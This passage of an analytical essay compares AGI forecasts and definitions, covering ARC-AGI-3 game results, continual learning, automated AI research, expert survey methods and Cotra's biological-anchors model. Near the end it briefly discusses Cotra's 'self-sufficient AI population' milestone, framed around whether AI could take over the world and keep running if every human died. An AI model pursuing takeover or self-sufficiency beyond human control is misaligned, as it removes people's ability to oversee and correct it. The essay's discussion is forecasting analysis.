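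Astra also learned efficiently. With the adapter, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that even a machine that solved the games would need much more exploration than a person. In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game's rules and for its own plans. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added others to handle fighting and moving guards. *Schema* (2026) studies agents that deliberately take this approach, writing programs to model unfamiliar environments. A program is a note that can record a skill as well as a fact, so notes may be able to capture some of what Patel thinks they cannot.

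It is less certain that the games measure only learning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results depend on perception rather than planning. If so, some of the improvement may have come from models getting better at reading a picture given as a grid of numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* disagrees, because a harness built around three of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of another game from 0% to 97.1% without changing the format of the grid. With the same harness, the model still scored 0% on yet another game.

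Training on similar games could also explain a high score. The foundation suspects this happened with its earlier puzzles, because a Gemini model used their colour code in its reasoning although nobody had told it the code. The private games differ from the public ones partly to make such training less useful, but a high score alone doesn't rule it out.

ARC Prize calls Astra a major advance but does not call it AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games cover a small part of this ability. They have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world, and the foundation said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra still loses more than a third of the marks with that harness.

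These results make part of Patel's argument out of date. Within a game, Astra tries something, observes the result and adjusts, as his saxophone student does. The rest of his argument concerns what happens after the game, and the results provide little evidence about that. People can finish most of the games in a few minutes, and everything a player needs to remember comes from one session. An editor in her sixth month needs to remember what she has learned over hundreds of videos, and her work has no rule that defines success.

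Efficient learning has not yet made Astra good at office work either. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business workflows across several applications. The two scores aren't on a common scale, but they show that a system can learn unfamiliar games faster than most people and still fail most of a set of office tasks. This supports Greenblatt's suspicion that something other than learning is often the obstacle. Cost may also be an obstacle. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $18 for each game they finished.

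### Automating AI research first

Even if most jobs require continual learning, people may not have to invent it. Companies could first automate AI research, and the automated researchers could then develop the missing abilities. In his reply to Patel's June essay, Kokotajlo attributed most of their disagreement to this possibility. He agreed that continual learning was missing, but expected automated programmers to speed up research so much that advances that seemed years away would arrive within months. Greenblatt also expected fully automated AI research to come before machines that learn from experience as efficiently as people do.

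Patel finds it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to learn from experience, a problem people have worked on for the better part of a century. He compares the idea to a shopkeeper who loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume.

The comparison is a little unfair, since an inventor does not need the ability she is inventing, just as people who could not fly designed the first aircraft. Patel would be right if research itself required continual learning, and it may well do so in year-long projects that rely on judgement built up from failed experiments. But AI research is unusually well suited to job-by-job training. A program can check many of its results, such as whether a change made a model more accurate, and AI companies, unlike the biologist's laboratory, can afford to train a model on their own code and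 records.

The policy researcher Helen Toner lists two separate milestones, fully automated AI research and AI that is as adaptable as people, and connects massive, irrecoverable job losses only with the second. If Kokotajlo is right, the first could bring about the second quite soon. Most work would still require continual learning, but AI capable of it would arrive sooner.

The companies report that this process has begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025, but that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct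 it and choose the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Later that month, Anthropic announced that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The 26% would also not imply a large increase in speed. If it were a share of working hours, and Claude did that share instantly, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ (1 − 0.26)). To double the speed, Claude would have to do half of the hours instantly, unless it also made people faster at the rest. It probably does make them faster, but the index does not measure by how much.

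Evidence from outside the companies gives little sign of a sustained doubling in research speed. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The score rose at nearly the same rate between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Research could still have accelerated while the index rose steadily, because each further advance may be harder than the last and progress also depends on computing power. But a steady rise is what one would expect if AI had so far taken over mostly the parts of research that were not limiting its speed.

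A small experiment suggests which parts those are. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two cases are not many, and newer models may do better. Still, writing the code for an experiment is close to the work models train on, whereas deciding whether to believe the result is more like the judgement that Patel's editors acquired over years.

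### Which jobs depend on learning

Continual learning is probably least necessary for work that many employers want done in much the same way and whose results are easy to check. Programming is the clearest example, but routine translation, standard bookkeeping and customer support that follows written rules also fit. An AI developer can train a model in these skills once and sell it to many employers, and a page of notes can cover most of what is specific to each customer. Much of mathematics fits too, even at a very high level, because a program can check a formal proof.

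Patel's case is strongest for work that depends on knowing particular people, places or projects. A personal assistant, a film editor, a manager and a laboratory technician all rely on things they learned after they were hired. The same is true of much physical work, because every home and building site is different. Patel points out that people need very little practice to do useful work by remote control with existing robots, so the hardware is not the main obstacle. Because machines don't learn as people do, companies have to collect examples of folding laundry and picking up dishes in a thousand different homes.

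A few kinds of work may need more than continual learning. Synthetic Minds' *Retiring “AGI”* argues that automation based on language models will never develop into a human-like mind, and doubts that it could invent a new science, found an original research programme or lead a company with real vision. But the essay concedes that hardly any people do these things, so even if it is right about all of them, machines could still do most paid work.

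Many occupations combine shared skills with local knowledge, so whether "most" work needs continual learning depends on how much of each is involved. Wage growth among people who stay with one employer provides some indirect evidence. Robert Topel estimated in 1991 that ten years in the same job raised the typical American man's wage by more than 25%, beyond what general experience would have added. Joseph Altonji and Robert Shakotko had earlier found a much smaller effect. On either estimate, employers pay mostly for skills that a worker could use elsewhere, which gives some reason to think a machine could be taught those skills in advance. But those skills include the ability to learn how things are done at a new workplace, and the wage figures can't separate that ability from the rest.

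## What AI forecasts ask, and how the definition moves the date

A forecaster who thinks most jobs require continual learning will expect machines to take over most work at about the time they match human cognition. A forecaster who thinks most jobs don't require it may expect the takeover years earlier. Most published forecasts don't show which view the forecaster holds, because each dates only one event, and these events differ more than their names suggest.

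The table below collects the best-known current forecasts. AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 edition. The newest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 but uses answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives its dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts, and the AI Futures Project is the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The Irish Times' *Will AI really kill most desk jobs* quotes Mustafa Suleyman,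 who runs Microsoft's AI division. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a small poll by the technology site Cybernews.

| Event | Who forecasts | When | Even odds by | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers | Oct 2023; Dec 2024 | 2047; 2042 | Economic |
| Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers | Oct 2023; Dec 2024 | 2116; 2098 | Economic |
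| Most of a panel agree that AI beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | The panel's experts; its superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | 2050; 2047 (if before 2100) | Economic |
| "Automated coder": AI can do all the coding at a leading AI company | Daniel Kokotajlo; Eli Lifland | Apr 2026 | About 2028; about 2030 | Economic, one occupation |
| AI fully automates most white-collar tasks done at a computer | Mustafa Suleyman | Feb 2026 | Feb–Aug 2027 (a flat prediction) | Economic |
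| "Weakly general AI": one system passes four tests | Metaculus users | Jul 2026 | Aug 2028 | Cognitive |
| "General AI": one system passes four harder tests | Metaculus users | Jul 2026 | Oct 2032 | Cognitive, plus one physical test |
| "Minimal AGI": AI can do the cognitive things people typically can | Shane Legg | Dec 2025 | 2028 | Cognitive |
| AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 103 AI researchers | Oct 2026 | 2029–2031 | Cognitive |
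| Economic growth speeds up about tenfold, dated from the brain's computation | Ajeya Cotra | 2020 | About 2050 | Mixed |
| AI systems could maintain and copy themselves with no people alive | Ajeya Cotra | Jan 2026 | Before 2036 | Mixed |

The purely cognitive forecasts fall between 2028 and the early 2030s, while the economic ones run from 2027 to 2116, so an economic definition doesn't by itself make a forecast late. The amount of work the definition covers seems to matter more, whether that is one occupation, most tasks at a computer, or all paid work.

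The table also mixes very different forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an event that excludes physical work and a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and allows the machine to cost five times as much as a person. In most respects this is easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than people do. Yet the institute's experts expect it by 2050, while the AI researchers expect the harder event by 2042. Isolating the effect of a definition requires asking the same kind of people about two definitions, as AI Impacts has done.

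### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,714 researchers when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked another 774 about the full automation of labour, defined as when developers could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. It told both groups to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The aggregate forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116.

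In every edition that asked both questions, AI researchers have put full automation of labour decades later than HLMI. This is very odd, because machines that can do every task can do the tasks that make up any occupation. Joining those tasks together is also something workers do, so "every task" ought to include it. The wording even makes the occupation question slightly easier to satisfy, since it requires only that the machines could be built. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than HLMI, or very soon after it.

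| Survey taken | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some respondents got the task question and others the occupation question, so the respondents didn't contradict themselves individually. Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the two groups should have held much the same opinions, and the difference between their answers must come from the questions.

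Part of the gap comes from how the survey turns probabilities into dates. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and looked up the year in which the average reached 50%. For HLMI, the average rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or about two percentage points a year. For full automation, it rose from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a point a year. If everyone raised their probabilities by five points, the HLMI date would come about two and a half years earlier and the full-automation date about ten years earlier. The gap in years therefore exaggerates the difference in opinion, though that difference is still large. A straight line between the two published points gives full automation roughly a 15% chance by 2047, compared with 50% for HLMI.

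Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap, but they point out some differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". That difference can't explain much of the gap. Even if respondents saw a 20% chance of a disruption that ruled out automation altogether, it would lower a 50% forecast only to 40%.

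The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before the full-automation question, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimate when that would happen. Someone who has just predicted that machines won't replace priests until 2150 can't consistently predict that they will replace everyone by 2050. Nobody asked the HLMI group to think of the hardest task. AI Impacts could easily test this explanation by asking half of a future HLMI group to name the task they think will be automated last before they estimate a date for HLMI.

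Respondents may also have understood the two events differently. "Every task" may suggest the short, well-specified problems on which AI researchers test their systems, whereas "surgeon" suggests a whole person with patients and colleagues. Some respondents may also have considered adoption despite the instruction to ignore it. Even Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed the survey, misread the question this way, describing its full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

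According to Portfolio, AI Impacts still doesn't know why the difference is so large, even after the newest edition of the survey. About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it found the names. The answers also predate every system discussed in the last few sections except GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

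The phrasing of a question can change the forecast date even when the event stays the same. In 2023, half of the respondents asked about HLMI gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of it, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave the probability of HLMI by fixed years, such as ten or twenty years ahead, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. The headline figure of 2047 combines the two.

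Such headlines usually omit the later date. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), the aggregate forecast excludes the answers about full automation, a choice the post itself describes with the word "biasedly". Headlines also tend to rename the event. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* turns a question about doing work better and more cheaply into a prediction about human-level intelligence. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) makes the same mistake easy. It reports that researchers surveyed in 2019 expected "human-level machine intelligence" by 2060, but the event was machines collectively doing almost all economically relevant tasks. The paper also uses the abbreviation HLMI for both "human-level" and "high-level" machine intelligence.

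### What would count as AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI more carefully than most, as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Its performance is compared with that of people in 2025, so the standard doesn't shift as people and jobs change, as it does with measures based on current wages.

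The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. If we treat the median answers as one person's beliefs, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. The experts also gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065 under the same assumption, which makes 60% overall. The overall chance would therefore pass 50% at around 2057, seven years later than the reported median.

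Panelists had to forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, rather than when it would arrive. A panelist who thinks that AGI will arrive in 2035, but that her colleagues will take ten years to admit it, should answer 2045. The institute uses this method because nobody can directly observe whether a machine outperforms professionals in every office occupation, but the method makes the results easy to misreport. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, complained that the institute had presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, when it was the experts' estimate of the share of the panel that would say such progress had happened. The institute corrected this.

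Metaculus takes the opposite approach and replaces judgement with a list of tests. For "weakly general AI", a single system has to do all of the following:

- pass a typed Turing test of the kind once held for the Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90% on a set of sentences in which only common sense reveals what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, from pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
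- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms of its first level with less than 100 hours of play.

The stronger question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test that allows pictures and sound, with judges who are trying to expose the machine. The system must also assemble a detailed model car from its instructions, answer 90% of questions across dozens of academic subjects with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems on the first attempt.

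These criteria require a system to match humans in both results and ability to learn, since the limits on exams and hours of play exclude systems that practised too much. Language models train on much of the internet, which contains far more than ten SAT papers, so a model could do the mathematics perfectly and still fail on a strict reading. Someone also has to run the tests and announce the results, so the August 2028 forecast depends partly on whether anyone chooses to train a suitable system on an old video game. None of the tests is a job, and a system could pass all eight before any occupation disappears.

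Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, defines "minimal AGI" as an agent that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. For more than a decade, he has given it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. "Full AGI", in his terms, would also match humanity's most exceptional achievements and would take some years longer. Hassabis, also at DeepMind, defines AGI as something close to Legg's full AGI, so the two could give different dates for "AGI" simply because they define the word differently.

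Under a cognitive definition, some researchers think AGI already exists. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% said that it did, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The definition requires a system to handle "a wide range" of intellectual tasks, including some it wasn't trained for, and Agüera y Arcas would say that language models did this years ago. The 22.3% is 23 of 103 respondents, and Playtech doesn't explain how Cybernews chose the respondents. Even so, probably nobody would answer that machines can already do every occupation.

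### Most tasks, one occupation, whole jobs

Suleyman predicts that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, referring to the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and others who work at a computer. The Irish Times notes that he may have meant that AI would have taken over this work, or only that it would be able to do it. If he meant only the latter, the prediction could come true in 2027 without anyone outside the AI industry noticing.

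The newspaper's main objection is that office jobs involve much more than computer work. It cites a Norwegian study in which meetings took up 12% of working hours and 14% of companies' wage bills, and the best-paying companies held more of them. This is a good reason to doubt that the jobs will vanish. But Suleyman's claim is about most tasks, and it could be true even if AI couldn't handle any meetings, because other work filled 88% of the hours. The failure rates on freelance projects are much better evidence against his claim.

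Forecasts for tasks are early partly because the standard for success is modest. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI's attempts at more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's list of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% by autumn 2025. If the trend lasts, models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. But success here means work of "minimally sufficient quality", whereas HLMI requires work better than a person's. The study also covered only tasks that a language model could attempt. Its projection is therefore compatible with the AI researchers' forecast of 2098 for every occupation.

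The panel's answers show a similar gap between automating a task and automating a job. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, two decades before AGI. The 2030 date may be too late. The experts expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes while the survey was still open. If the horizon doubles about every four months, it would reach eight hours less than half a year later. The experts may have underestimated progress toward AGI as well, but faster progress on software tasks is weak evidence about the other office occupations, which are most of what their definition covers.

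The AI Futures Project narrows the question to a single occupation, programming. It forecasts when an automated coder could do all the coding at a company developing AGI. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecast more than a year earlier, partly because METR's horizon was doubling faster than they had assumed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that AI research may be among the first kinds of work to be automated, partly because automating it would give a company a big advantage over its competitors.

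A forecast of an automated coder is about the economy only in a narrow sense, because programmers at a few companies are a tiny part of the workforce. Forecasters care about the coder because they expect it to speed up everything that follows. They give a separate date for an AI that beats the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the gap between the two dates reflects how much they think automated coding will help. A reader who doubts that it will help much can accept the first date but reject the second.

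NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports an August 2026 survey of 1,334 Anthropic employees. They expect AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, compared with 28% among American workers asked about their own jobs. Yet 95% of the employees expect Anthropic to employ more people in a year's time. The two answers cover different periods, and a fast-growing company can hire while it automates, but evidently very few of these employees equate AI doing most of their work with losing their jobs.

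### Dating a boom from the brain

Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which she wrote for Open Philanthropy, combined the two notions within one model. The event she wanted to date was economic. She called AI transformative if it changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which she took to mean economic growth about ten times as fast as today's. But she estimated how much computation this would take from the human brain, roughly as follows:

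1. The brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second.
2. Training a program with comparable abilities might take as little computation as one brain performs between birth and the age of 32. That is about a billion seconds, so about 10²⁴ calculations. Or it might take as much as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed, about 10⁴¹. Four further estimates lie mostly in between.
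3. Chips get cheaper, algorithms get more efficient and budgets grow, so one can project when a developer could afford each amount.
4. Weighting the estimates by plausibility gives a chance of about 50% by 2050.

Cotra assumed that a program trained on this scale could do the kinds of work that transform an economy, and that the economy would respond fairly soon. Someone could accept every figure in Cotra's model and still reject the date, because a few tasks that only people can do might hold growth down, as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

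The best-known objection, made by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, is that the amount of computation a brain uses is almost no help in estimating how much a machine with a different design would need. He pointed out that Hans Moravec had used a similar method in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010. The examples in earlier sections support him, because they show that a machine can need far less than a person or far more. A calculator adds with a minute fraction of the machinery in a child's head, while AlphaZero needed some 200 lifetimes of chess to learn the game.

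Cotra's lowest and highest estimates differ by 17 factors of ten, which corresponds to 85 years if the computation a developer can afford grows tenfold every five years. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on the weights she gives the estimates, and those weights come from judgement more than from biology. Cotra could reply that the brain is the only working example anyone has, and that her spread of estimates allows for a good deal of ignorance, but the date would still depend mostly on the weights.

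In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040, partly because she was forecasting a less demanding event. She had been picturing a system that could do a wide range of professional work, but she now thought that automating AI research might be enough, because that research would then produce the other capabilities.

### Two forecasters who agree about cognition

Economists sometimes forecast AI's abilities separately from their effects. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) describes a survey of 69 economists, along with AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports that the economists gave a 14% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, meaning AI that does years of research in days and can act as independently as a chief executive. They also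 predicted what would happen to employment if progress were that rapid.

Under rapid progress, the surveyed economists expected the share of American adults who are working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 59.3% by 2030. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports that for 2050 they expected 55% with rapid progress and 59.2% with slow progress. They therefore expected participation to be only about four percentage points lower with AI that has a chief executive's abilities than with AI not much better than today's. They may be badly wrong, and their range for the rapid case runs from 45.5% to 61%. But because the survey had separate questions about each step, a reader can see exactly where they disagree with someone who expects mass unemployment.

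The same method helps with the automation of work. Take two imaginary forecasters, Ines and Omar. Both give a 30% chance that machines will match the full range of human cognition by 2035, and both think that if they do, there is a 90% chance that machines will be able to do most remote work by then. They disagree about the other 70%. Ines gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do most remote work without matching human cognition, through training for one job after another. Omar thinks that most jobs require a human ability to learn, and gives this only 5%. Their chances of automation by 2035 are:

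Ines: 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 62%

Omar: 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 30.5%

A journalist who asks Ines and Omar about "AGI" with cognition in mind will report that they agree, while one who has work in mind will report that Ines is twice as confident as Omar. Ines is more confident because she thinks remote work requires less than Omar thinks it does, but the second journalist may wrongly conclude that she is more impressed by the progress of AI.

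They should also react differently to news. Suppose a breakthrough in continual learning persuades both to raise the chance of full human cognition by 2035 from 30% to 50%. Omar's forecast for automation rises by 17 points, to 47.5%, but Ines's rises by only 8, to 70%, because she thought automation was likely in any case. If both became certain that machines would not match human cognition by 2035, Ines would still give automation a 50% chance, while Omar would give it only 5%.

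Suppose it is 2035 and machines can do most remote work, but nobody has tested how they learn or think. Worlds with full human cognition made up 27 of Omar's 30.5 percentage points, so he should be 89% confident that the machines have it. They made up 27 of Ines's 62 points, so she should be only 44% confident. Whether success at work is evidence of human cognition depends almost entirely on how likely the forecaster thought that success would be without it, and a forecaster who publishes only a date for "AGI" leaves that probability out.

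### Clearer questions

In January 2026, Cotra used her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to propose a milestone that avoids the word AGI. She disagrees with people who had claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition, and mentions that the model couldn't run a profitable vending machine. But she finds the argument unproductive, because phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" mean different things to different people. She would rather forecast a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks this might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

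The milestone makes disagreements visible. Many people who think AGI is already here would find Cotra's date absurd, since today's systems could not mine quartz, make chips from it or keep the electricity on. The milestone also requires both ability and deployment. AI systems that could run power stations would not count if people still ran every station and no robots were there to take over. Cotra considers this requirement an advantage, because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate themselves within a couple of years of being able to, and anyone who expects a longer delay has a real disagreement with her.

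Cotra's self-sufficiency test is less useful for dating either event in this comparison. She chose it because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would soon stop running. With no patients, pupils or clients left, the systems would not need to do much of the work on Nilsson's list, such as that of the home health aide or the marriage counsellor. But they would have to discover new science as their supplies ran out, which most workers never do. Nobody can run the test either, and Cotra expects a confusing period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and it is unclear how much the machines need them.

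Aguilera Briones proposes a way to judge whether a definition can settle a claim, without choosing a milestone. The method scores each definition on five criteria, then examines who wrote it, who profits from it, who decides whether a system has met it, whether outsiders can check, and who may change it later. Aguilera Briones tested the method on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, human mental tests and learning efficiency did not, and economic definitions were inconclusive.

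The forecasts in the table differ in who decides whether they came true. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel votes on whether its own forecasts were right. Metaculus has written criteria, which its staff interpret. Nobody has that role for Legg's or Suleyman's forecast, so in August 2027 Suleyman could say he was right because AI can do most office tasks, and his critics could say he was wrong because people still do them. He could have prevented this by naming the tasks, the standard of work and a judge in advance. For the five criteria, Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so it is not yet known whether a second person using the method would reach the same verdicts.

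## Why the two are treated as one

In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia both announced that AGI had arrived. Neither made clear whether he meant that machines could do most paid work or that they could think as broadly as people. Careful forecasters date those events separately, but many people still treat them as one, partly out of habits that were once reasonable and partly, it seems, because the term "AGI" has been worth a lot of money.

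### The expectation that abilities would rise together

Toner traces the confusion to an old assumption that AI would progress smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, or from preschooler to PhD graduate. On that path, AI would meet all the definitions of AGI at about the same time. It would become able to do people's jobs just as it came to learn like people and match their range of abilities, so a single term would cover all three.

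Early predictions often assumed that machines would gain human abilities together. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", as Scientific American quotes him. He probably wouldn't have put these abilities in one prediction if he had thought they might arrive decades apart. The assumption came naturally from watching people, whose abilities correlate, and especially children, who get better at nearly everything as they grow.

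The differences between the two also looked small when both were decades away. Toner compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single thing from far away but is spread over a large area up close. Suppose that machines will be able to do most office work in 2030 and will match the full range of human abilities in 2045. For Minsky in 1970, those events were 60 and 75 years away, and nobody could forecast precisely enough for the 15-year gap to matter. In 2026 they are four and 19 years away, and a student choosing a career should care which of them a forecast is about.

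The assumption has since failed. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination not seen at any stage of a child's development. Toner notes that serious people claimed AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. She thinks the term may have stopped being useful as early as 2022, because the first ChatGPT was plainly general in some sense but below human level at most things.

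Her account explains well why using one word for both once did little harm. But not everyone made the assumption. In 1960, Simon had already distinguished what machines could do from what employers would pay to have them do. Her account also can't explain why people still use one word now that AI's abilities are so obviously uneven.

### From making coffee to office work

Another cause is that the usual definitions of AGI now leave out much of what people do. As Mitchell described, they narrowed to whatever a person can do at a computer because progress in robotics was slow. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* begins its history of the definitions with chores such as making a cup of coffee and reports that many people later settled for only the "economically valuable" part of that computer work.

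One serious proposal for testing AGI, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, is to see whether a machine can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The machine would have to find the kitchen, recognise an unfamiliar coffee maker, guess which cupboard holds the cups and avoid breaking them. Almost any adult can do this and almost nobody earns a living by it, so the test clearly distinguishes ordinary human ability from paid work. When a definition of AGI leaves out physical activity, replicating human cognition and automating economic tasks seem to overlap heavily. Such a definition also excludes the easiest counterexample to a claim of AGI, which is a household chore that the machine can't do.

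The order of events was less tidy than Science News suggests. It dates the term AGI to the mid-20th century, decades before Gubrud used it in 1997. OpenAI's charter referred to economically valuable work in 2018, when language models could do hardly any office work, and its wording does not exclude physical jobs. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI based on a "wide range of nonphysical tasks", including learning new skills, whether or not anyone would pay for them. Some definitions dropped physical work, some dropped unpaid activity, and some, such as METR's, dropped both. Slow progress in robotics is a good explanation for dropping physical work, but it doesn't explain dropping unpaid activity.

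### Work comes with grades and prices

One reason to leave them out is that paid work is easier to measure. An employer can find out whether a machine can draft a contract by showing the draft to a lawyer, without needing a theory of how lawyers think, and the lawyer's usual fee shows roughly what the draft is worth. A researcher who wants to know whether the machine reasons has to decide what reasoning is and which results would be evidence of it, and psychologists have argued about such questions for more than a century. Arseny Moskvichev, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Science News that "the problem is that we don't know what we want".

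Morris accepts that there are "important scientific questions" about how language models produce their output and whether they replicate anything human. She and her colleagues nevertheless chose to grade systems only on what they do. This was a sensible start, although they did not specify which tasks to use or how many a system must perform to count as general.

Prices in financial markets also reflect whether investors expect the economic event. In Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026), the economist Basil Halperin recommends watching real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save, and firms want to borrow more to invest, so rates rise. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about one point to real rates. Real rates have risen by three or four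 points since 2021, but he attributes some of this to the technology companies' own spending, and Astra seems to have added little. He also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell by more than a tenth of a point, on average, around major model releases. Halperin thinks this would suggest that the releases disappointed investors.

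No comparable market exists for cognition, and it is easy to use interest rates as a substitute measure. Roytburg's article quotes Halperin's opinion that AI has not matched a well-educated adult, and a few paragraphs later describes interest rates as the cleaner signal of AGI. But machines could match a well-educated adult in every ability while regulation or a few bottleneck tasks kept growth, and therefore rates, about the same. A five-point jump in rates might show that investors expected a boom, but it wouldn't show how the machines think.

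The advantage of measuring work is also smaller than it looks, as the conflicting results of GDPval and the Remote Labor Index showed in 2025.

### Mental words for machine output

People also describe what machines produce in words that imply a mind. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell calls such words "wishful mnemonics", a phrase she takes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976 McDermott complained about programmers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believed it understood. He suggested that they name it "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anybody that it understood.

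Mitchell found the same habit in later descriptions of AI, such as IBM's claim that its Watson system could read all the world's medical texts in seconds. Researchers also name benchmarks after the abilities they hope to measure. When a program beats the human score on a test of "reading comprehension", journalists report that computers now read better than people, although the test may only have required finding the right phrase in a short passage.

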